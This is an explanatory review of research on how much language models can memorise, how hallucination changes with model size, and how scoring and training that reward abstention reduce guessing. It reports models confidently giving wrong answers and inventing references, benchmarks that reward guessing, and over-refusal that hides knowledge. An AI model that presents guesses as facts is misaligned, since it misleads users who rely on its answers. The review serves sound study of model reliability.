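Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random token sequences and calculated how much each model helped to compress its training data. As they added data, the amount stored rose to a limit and stayed there. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also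 found that capacity grows in proportion to model size. It estimates that memorising the roughly 15 billion facts in the public database Wikidata would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Real models have much less room for rare facts than these figures suggest. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000. When there was seven times as much useless text as useful text, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Skills and general knowledge also use parameters, and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that this leaves a capacity for random facts orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count. However, *The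 Cost of Compression* (2026) points out that real knowledge is more redundant than random facts, so it should need less storage.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier researchers underestimated capacity by training too briefly and tuning their settings too little. They trained small one-layer transformers on each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a network needed to memorise a set of random facts grew only with the logarithm of their number, across sets of 45 to 49,920. However, they count the embedding table separately, and it grows with the number of entities because it holds a list of numbers for each one. Random facts can't take up less space than their information content, so most of the storage must be in that table. The result is therefore weak evidence that a large model could hold far more facts per parameter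 when the table's parameters are included.

### A test of obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested recall in real models with 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Some ask what year a museum or bridge opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of related work. Li sorted the questions by giving them to six models of increasing capability. For example, a question belongs to the fifth tier if Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, answered it correctly but Qwen 3, with 235 billion, did not. None of the six correctly answered any question in the seventh tier.

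The overall score is the average accuracy across the tiers. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, so the test understates the knowledge of models that often decline to answer. Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, such as those about researchers who share a name.

In 93 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and size accounted for 91% of the variance in their scores. The gain varied greatly between tiers:

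| Tier | Least capable of the six models to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 points |
| 7 | none | 2.2 points |

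Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the network into parts called experts and runs only a few of them for each token. Among these models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variance in accuracy, and the number active for each token explained 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), who independently checked Li's first version in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, caution that part of this difference arises because the models' active parameter counts are so similar. But Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment also suggests that total size matters more. Their models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. A fact can be stored in any of the experts, so the idle ones still add to what the model can recall.

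Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models. The benefit was largest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh. Reasoning can help a model retrieve stored facts but can't supply arbitrary facts that the model hasn't stored.

### Why newer models of the same size don't know more

By one estimate, known as the densing law, the number of parameters needed for a given level of capability halves about every 3.5 months. If recall followed this pattern, accuracy on Li's questions would rise by 1.29 points a month among models of the same size. The actual rise, across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size.

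Li's explanation is that arbitrary facts, unlike skills, can't be compressed. Better training data and methods can help a small model learn general procedures, such as long division, but they can't reduce the information it must store to recall the years in which thousands of museums opened.

Sturb and LawrenceC also found no trend over time after allowing for differences between developers and between model families. However, they found Li's size estimates for closed models unreliable. Correcting the scoring and removing ambiguous questions reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised version gives wide ranges instead. The 15.9-point figure doesn't depend on those estimates, because it comes from models with published sizes.

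### From 60% to 95%

If Li's straight line continued, raising accuracy from 60% to 95% would take 35/15.9 = 2.2 tenfold increases in parameters, or growth of about 160 times, from about 180 billion to about 28 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so if the training text also grew 160-fold, training would take about 25,000 times the compute.

The line might not continue, because it is an average of seven S-shaped curves, one for each tier. Accuracy in each tier stays low until models reach a certain size, then rises steeply and levels off. The average looks straight as long as one tier starts to rise when another levels off. Li chose the tiers to cover a wide range of model sizes, so a different mix of questions would give a different slope.

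Even a model that answered every question in the first six tiers correctly would need 65% in the seventh, which has the hardest questions, to average 95%. The best models score between 22% and 28% there, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses. The calibration also includes very few models with a trillion or more parameters, so it provides little evidence about the slope beyond that point.

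Accuracy could also rise faster than the line suggests. In the sixth tier, GPT-5.5 scores 67%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the calibration, scores 17% without reasoning and 46% with it. Accuracy in this tier may therefore have begun its steep rise, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5.5's size. Training text that repeats obscure facts more often would also raise accuracy.

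### Combining size with topic frequency

How often a fact appears matters more than how famous its subject is. Among the most prominent subjects in Li's test, models correctly recalled 73% of names but only 47% of founding years. Their accuracy on bridge opening years was 22 points lower than the bridges' prominence would predict. Li suggests this is because most texts that mention a bridge leave out the opening year, whereas references to a journal keep repeating information about it.

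Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A program compared each reference's title, authors, year and other details with real records, and a language model judged its relevance. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

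For 16 models that use all their parameters for every token, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of catalogued works on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The formula gives these values for the two extreme topics:

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
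|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

By these coefficients, having ten times as many works on a topic improves quality about as much as doubling the model's size. Size explained 42% of the variance in quality, and topic frequency explained another 18%. Much of the remaining 40% probably comes from training, since models of equal size differed in quality by up to 0.23. The number of catalogued works is also only a rough guide to how often a topic appears in training text.

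Smith and colleagues explain the formula by comparing recall to hearing a signal through noise. A network has fewer independent directions in its internal space than facts to store, so the facts overlap (called superposition) and interfere with one another during recall. Frequent mention strengthens a fact's signal, while extra parameters reduce the interference by providing more directions. With *N* directions, the typical overlap between two facts is about 1/√*N*. Recall succeeds when the signal is stronger than the interference. If signal and interference follow power laws in frequency and size, the logarithm of their ratio is a weighted sum of log₁₀ *S* and log₁₀ *P*, as in the formula. The data are consistent with this account, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that other accounts could fit them too.

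Llama 3.1 405B also recalled less famous papers than the 8B version did. The papers it recalled correctly had a median of 806 citations, compared with 2,419 for the 8B model. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book with different publication years. Mid-sized models often cited real papers but got some details wrong.

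One of the paper's authors co-founded the service that checked the references. When human reviewers tested the service, it had not certified any invented reference as real, but it had failed to confirm 11% of the real ones. The models also chose which papers to cite, so their scores probably reflect the work they recalled best.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the largest model used to fit the curve, which had 405 billion parameters.

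### Learning every fact in the training text

When a commercial model gets a fact wrong, researchers usually can't tell whether its training text omitted the fact or the model failed to learn it. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on a database of facts. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person's name, "date of birth" and a date. The researchers then gave the models a subject and relation, and counted the completion as a hallucination if it matched none of the answers in the training data.

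The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. On a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training reduced hallucination. With about 6.5 million facts, the largest model hallucinated about 5% of the time after the longest training. Always choosing the most likely answer reduced this to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions with several, such as which tracks are on an album.

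To reduce the hallucination rate on facts in the training data to 5%, a model had to be about ten times the compute-optimal size that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law recommends for that amount of text. Models also needed at least 20 passes through the data to get near the lowest rate for their size, whereas developers at the time usually made only one or a few. Training on ten times as many facts made hallucination more common at any given model size and number of passes. More text usually lowers a model's loss, but here it added more facts to memorise. Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts outside the training data, and long training eventually raised that error rate.

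Hron and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors, but the remaining errors were harder to detect. The classifiers they trained to detect hallucinations had worse combined precision and recall for the larger models.

The factor of ten probably doesn't apply directly to ordinary text, which repeats many facts in different words. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested more typical training text in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, using models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They looked for the model size that performed best for a fixed amount of compute, where a larger model has to be trained on less data. The best size was larger for questions about knowledge than for computer code. The difference remained when the training mixes had equal shares of relevant text, and they suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

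This supports Hron and colleagues' conclusion that facts need more parameters than standard scaling laws recommend, but it doesn't confirm how many more. Roberts and colleagues looked for the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, while the factor of ten is the increase needed to make errors rare. In their smallest experiments, changing the amount of factual material in the test text used to choose a model's size shifted the best size by more than 30%. At the three largest compute budgets, the shift was smaller but still above 10%.

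### Recognising the subject but missing the details

Most questions involve more than one fact, and larger models improve at different rates on different parts of an answer. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of randomly chosen people, places and works, with three specified details in each. For example, a question about the actor Robin Williams asks for his occupation, place of birth and children. A program first compares the answer with a description of the subject. If the two match, it checks the three details and counts any omitted detail as wrong.

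| Model | Answers that didn't match the subject | Details wrong or missing when the subject matched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 55.0% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 27.1% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 10.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5, size undisclosed | 8.2% | 23.9% |

The first column leaves out cases where the model declined to answer. The average share of answers about the wrong subject fell from 54.75% for the smallest models (8 to 32 billion parameters) to 11.91% for the larger commercial ones. The share of wrong or missing details fell less steeply, from about 52% to 27%. The two Llama 3.1 models show much the same pattern within one family. Size isn't the only influence, since Llama 3.3 did far better than the similarly sized Qwen 2.5.

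When the larger commercial models recognised the subject, about 41% of their answers had all three details right, and another 40% had exactly one wrong or missing. For the smallest models, 13% of such answers had all three right. The checking program makes mistakes, agreeing with human judges on 79% of decisions about subjects and 88% about details. Even so, the difference between subjects and details fits the results on names and founding years. Texts about a person nearly always give the name and often the occupation, but far fewer give the place of birth, so a model can describe someone correctly and still get the birthplace wrong.

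## Do larger models guess less when they do not know?

A larger model recalls more facts, so there are fewer questions it can't answer. When it doesn't know an answer, its size is a poor predictor of whether it will admit that or guess. How developers train the model and how familiar the subject looks seem to matter more.

### Accuracy and guessing on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience measures how well models recall facts and whether they hold back when they do not know. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system built on GPT-5 to write its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities, and each has a short, exact answer that few people outside the field would know. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to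 one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. The grading program marks "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted.

Models take the test without a search tool and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. In the first round, in November 2025, 35 of the 36 models still attempted at least 65% of the questions.

The table combines those results with later ones from Artificial Analysis. Where the company gives only a model's accuracy and net score, subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of questions the model answered wrongly. Dividing that by the share it didn't answer correctly gives its hallucination rate.

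| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | Right answers, of all right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 49% | 31% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
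| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 56% | 91% | 40% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 55% | 49% | 22% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026, harder version | 79% | 57% | 12% | 87% |

In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered equally many questions correctly, but GPT-5 guessed more often on the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answered far fewer correctly than either, and it gave the fewest wrong answers of the four models compared because it declined more often. Declining more often didn't make the answers it gave more trustworthy, since 42% of them were right, about the same share as for GPT-5.

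Among models with published sizes, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were clearly more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano had a better net score than some models of similar or larger size. Llama 3.1 405B, by then an old model, beat Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters and does better on tests of general ability.

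The current version of the test, v1.1, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. Claude Fable 5.2 still leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis. It is wrong on 12% of all questions, or 57% of those it doesn't get right. (Model A in the invented example at the start has the same scores.) Memorisation probably doesn't explain such high scores. Across 86 models, average net scores on the published and secret questions differed by 0.2 points, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated.

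Fable 5.2's 12% is the chance that someone who asks questions like these gets a false answer. For someone with harder questions, the 57% is a better guide. If the model could answer only 30% of them and guessed as readily as before, 40% of its replies would be wrong (57% of the remaining 70%).

The comparison with Grok 4 indicates that nearly all of the reduction in wrong answers comes from knowing more answers. If Fable 5.2 had guessed as readily as Grok 4 when it did not know the answer, it would still have been wrong on only 13% of questions, compared with 39% for Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus, Anthropic's leading model in the 2025 results, had a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2 but gave more than twice as many wrong answers. These comparisons are approximate because the questions changed.

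Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current test, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%. Carbon answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of Fable 5.2's share, but it must also answer fewer questions correctly. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64, at different settings), so Carbon's net score can be no higher than 64. Given how few wrong answers Carbon gives, its accuracy can therefore be no more than about 65%.

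If its accuracy were 60%, it would be wrong on 1.6% of questions, and Fable 5.2 would have the better net score as long as the penalty for a wrong answer was less than 1.8 times the credit for a right one. Fable 5.2 might suit a student revising for a quiz, but a pharmacist checking a dose might prefer the model that declines to answer more often.

### Differences between developers and releases

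The two Gemini models in the March 2026 results are close to a controlled comparison. Their accuracy on the same test differed by one point, while the hallucination rate fell from about 91% to 49%. Google doesn't publish their sizes, but recall of obscure facts depends heavily on size, so two models from one developer with almost equal recall are probably similar in size. If so, the drop in guessing must have come mostly from something else, presumably post-training.

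Li found equally large differences on the obscure questions used to estimate how much models know. Claude models guessed on 3% to 28% of the facts they didn't know, and small models in Google's Gemma family guessed on 89% to 97%. The Claude models are presumably much larger than the small Gemmas, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the developer. But the 8% rate of LFM3-1.7B on AA-Omniscience is evidence that a small model doesn't have to guess.

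Rates also vary among models from the same developer. Google's Gemma and Gemini 4 Carbon are near opposite ends of the range. Anthropic's models appear to guess relatively little on Li's questions, yet Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to more than half of the AA-Omniscience questions it does not answer correctly. Different questions and instructions may account for some of this variation, so a rate from one test is a weak guide to a model's behaviour on another.

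A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it declines to answer too often. Li warns that in models with heavy safety training, a tendency to refuse can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 20, for a hallucination rate of 50%. If its developer makes it more cautious and it withholds 20 of the correct answers, it has 40 right, 20 wrong and 40 abstentions. Its hallucination rate drops to 33%, even though it gives as many wrong answers as before.

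Guesses also follow patterns that related models share. Li could tell whether two models shared weights or a training history from how often they gave the same wrong answers about rare facts. A user who checks one model's answer against a related model may therefore get the same error twice.

### Recognising a gap and admitting it

Early evidence suggested that larger models have a better internal signal of whether they can answer a question correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the larger models assigned probabilities that better matched how often they were right, provided the options were suitably formatted. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

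Two other experiments didn't use a list of options. In one, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In the other, researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they could answer it. On new kinds of question, these predictions still helped to separate questions the models could answer from those they couldn't, but the percentages were no longer reliable.

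Size seems to help less in newer models, since *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that size made little difference to the calibration of base models. Even a well-calibrated model can guess when it is unsure.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, and sorted their replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Early GPT models often avoided questions. Later ones seldom did, and they often gave plausible wrong answers to questions the earlier models had avoided. People who checked the answers often missed errors on difficult questions.

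The later GPT models had more post-training as well as more parameters, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Avoidance also included replies that wandered off the question, so losing some of it did little harm. Still, GPT-5's 81% hallucination rate a year later fits the pattern Zhou and colleagues described. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4%, so making models larger and more helpful doesn't inevitably produce that pattern.

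### Long answers with citations

Short questions make it easy to count abstentions, but people also ask for explanations, which contain many claims. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such answers using 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model wrote a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so every conversation had three turns. The tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming, where sources are often unavailable.

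An automated judge then extracted individual claims, looked up the cited sources and read them in full where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described its questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For programming, the judge marked a whole reply as a hallucination if it used a package or function that didn't exist. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human readers 97% of the time on whether the source was right and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

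The models date from 2025, but readers can use the results to examine several influences separately. The last column averages the four subjects.

| What differs | Models compared | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Size | GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 | 85.1%, 75.9%, 71.8% |
| Size and capability | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 79.5%, 65.6%, 60.0% |
| Generation | GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | 71.8%, 58.8% |
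| Reasoning | GPT-5.2 without and with reasoning | 58.8%, 53.8% |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.2 without and with reasoning | 75.8%, 76.8% |
| Web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, without and with search | 53.8%, 38.2% |
| Web search | Claude Opus 4.5 without and with search | 60.0%, 30.2% |

Larger models in the same family made fewer unsupported claims. GPT-5.2's rate was 13 points lower than GPT-5's, a difference about as large as that between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5, though OpenAI may also have changed the model size between generations.

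These rates are the share of claims that failed, whereas the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is the share of missed questions that a model answered wrongly. A larger model could do better here because it knows more, even if it is no more willing to leave something out. The fall with size is therefore good evidence that larger models give more accurate long answers, but weak evidence that they guess less.

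Web search had the largest effect, mostly because it helped models find real sources. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Claims that the source didn't support were harder to eliminate, and with search they still made up 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved, so a model could find the right paper and still have to guess at its contents. With search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, as did Opus 4.5's on programming questions, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

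In the subjects that required citations, models made more errors later in the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared in a later one. A model receives the whole conversation as context, so its earlier mistakes become part of the text it continues. In programming, the error rate fell from turn to turn, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

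### Does more reasoning reduce guessing?

Reasoning can expose a model's uncertainty, but it can also produce arguments for a guess. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% with a medium amount, and fell to 25.7% with a large amount. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

Higher effort also made answers longer. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at the lowest setting and 1,073 at the highest. At the same error rate, a longer answer contains more false claims, which is worse for a reader who needs every claim to be right.

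On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2's results are nearly the same at its three highest effort settings. Its accuracy rises from 77% to 78% to 79%, while its implied hallucination rate stays between 57% and 59%. The extra reasoning helps the model answer a few more questions correctly, but doesn't make it noticeably more likely to say when it doesn't know the answer.

### Subjects a model half knows

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, using 350 short questions to test when models abstain. Some questions were about real but obscure things, such as artworks by little-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others had the same wording but were about made-up artworks and papers. Models tended to abstain on the made-up items and to give false answers about the obscure ones.

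They hypothesise that the model can recognise an invented title as unfamiliar because the training text never mentions it. An obscure paper would be mentioned a few times, enough for the model to recognise the subject but not to learn the details. The model would then guess because a guess has some chance of being right.

Li describes a case of this involving Hackergame, an annual computer security contest run by students at a Chinese university, whose challenges have distinctive titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o had learned that the contest existed but invented challenge names when asked about it. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest. A model that had never encountered Hackergame might have been more reliable than GPT-4o, because it would have had less basis for confidence in its answer.

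If half-known subjects attract guesses, scaling could raise a model's hallucination rate without changing its caution at all. Suppose two models both guess wrongly on 80% of the half-known questions they miss and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, and take the same 100-question test:

| | Half-known questions missed | Unfamiliar questions missed | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
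| Small model | 20 | 70 | 16 + 14 = 30 | 30/90 = 33% |
| Large model | 25 | 5 | 20 + 1 = 21 | 21/30 = 70% |

The large model gives fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is twice as high because it recognises most of the subjects it gets wrong. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. KGHaluBench found that larger models were much better at recognising a subject than at getting its details right. This may partly explain why Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is no lower than Claude 4.1 Opus's, despite its much greater knowledge.

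On this kind of question, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain considerably more, especially on obscure items, but made DeepSeek's models abstain less. Fan and colleagues suggest that effective reasoning makes a model better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge, but two model families are too few to establish this.

### Are invented references disappearing?

Some well-known kinds of hallucination have become much rarer. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to show how each effect changed with release date. They classified a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight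 had persisted and three had become stronger.

Invented references are among the expired findings. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented references, though some other recent models still invented them. The problem can remain after a finding is labeled expired, because an effect that started at 55% counts as expired once the trend reaches 11%.

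Larger models hallucinated less about specialised subjects and invented fewer software package names, but they did not stop doing either. The finding on specialised subjects fits the results on half-known subjects, since specialised topics have few well-documented papers to cite, while popular ones have many.

Queen and Zou's trend follows release date rather than model size. They tested both large and small models, and over those two years developers also changed training data, post-training and the use of reasoning. The study is strong evidence that newer models invent fewer references, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from scaling.

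Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online archives and found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works after language models came into wide use. A conservative estimate is 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. They were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly, in papers whose style suggested AI assistance, and among small teams and early-career researchers.

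This doesn't contradict Queen and Zou. Researchers who published in 2025 used models from that year or earlier, and even if models rarely invent references, many false ones will appear when enough people use the tools. Yin also found that the invented references disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent. A model that guesses from what it has read most often would produce the same bias, and a famous name makes a false reference harder to spot. Preprint moderation and journal publication removed only a fraction of the invented references.

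## What reduces hallucination besides scale?

Scoring wrong answers below blanks on tests can discourage language models from guessing. Most tests give both zero, so a model can only gain by guessing when it doesn't know the answer, and developers who pick the model with the best score tend to pick one that guesses. Changing the scoring requires no extra parameters or training text, but it can't supply knowledge a model lacks.

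### Scoring that makes abstention worthwhile

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive only when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the model should answer only if

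*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, a 1-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Awarding *t* points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer has the same effect, where *t* is the threshold written as a fraction.

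Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations earns 5 or 6.

On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest, so it ranked lower on accuracy despite making far fewer errors. When researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini, answering 21.8% correctly against 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Guessing added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so most of its abstentions had been justified.

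The main experiment used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to test a simple way to reduce errors. Each of four models answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives shares of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are the accuracy minus the published net score, so they may be off by a percentage point.

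| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It can't catch an error that a model repeats. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy score would leave it out.

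Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rules to each question, which they call an open rubric. With a stated penalty of 1, the check improved every model's net score, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. With no penalty, the models were instructed never to abstain, so they chose the better of their two answers instead. Accuracy also rose by one or two points in that case, which is evidence for making a second attempt rather than for abstaining.

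Just stating the penalty helped some models considerably. Without the agreement check, it raised Grok 4's net score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, with no retraining. But the models remained overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. Users also rarely state a penalty in their questions, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment can't show whether larger models benefit more, because the developers don't publish the models' sizes.

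### Rewarding abstention during training

Developers can build the same incentive into reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For each question, the model writes several responses, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, this reward favours the abstentions, whereas a reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer would score them the same. If a group also contains right answers, abstentions can fall below the average, which discourages needless refusals.

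The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B when it answered from memory, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The three-way reward produced 43 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the two-way reward, but 6 fewer right ones. Users would also get no answer to nearly half of their questions.

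The researchers repeated the training on models of different sizes. The next table gives results for the Qwen 2.5 family on CRAG, a set of factual questions that the models received along with retrieved documents.

| Parameters | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.1% → 38.1% | 45.4% → 16.2% | 9.5% → 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% | 12.6% → 32.3% |
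| 32 billion | 56.2% → 58.2% | 27.1% → 18.2% | 16.7% → 23.6% |

Before training, the largest model gave far fewer wrong answers than the smallest. Afterwards, all three gave wrong answers at about the same rate, but the larger models gave more right answers and abstained less. The smallest model therefore had the biggest reduction in errors, but it also lost the most accuracy (7 points). After this training, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 (21.0% against 28.3%, averaged over the four sets), but also fewer right ones (50.9% against 65.1%).

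A developer can change how often a model abstains by changing the score for an abstention. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *a*, answering has the higher expected score only when the model's confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2. Raising *a* from −0.5 to 0.5 raises this threshold from 25% to 75%. In the experiment, this change increased Llama 3.1 8B's abstentions on CRAG from 15.4% to 33.7% and reduced its wrong answers from 26.9% to 15.8%.

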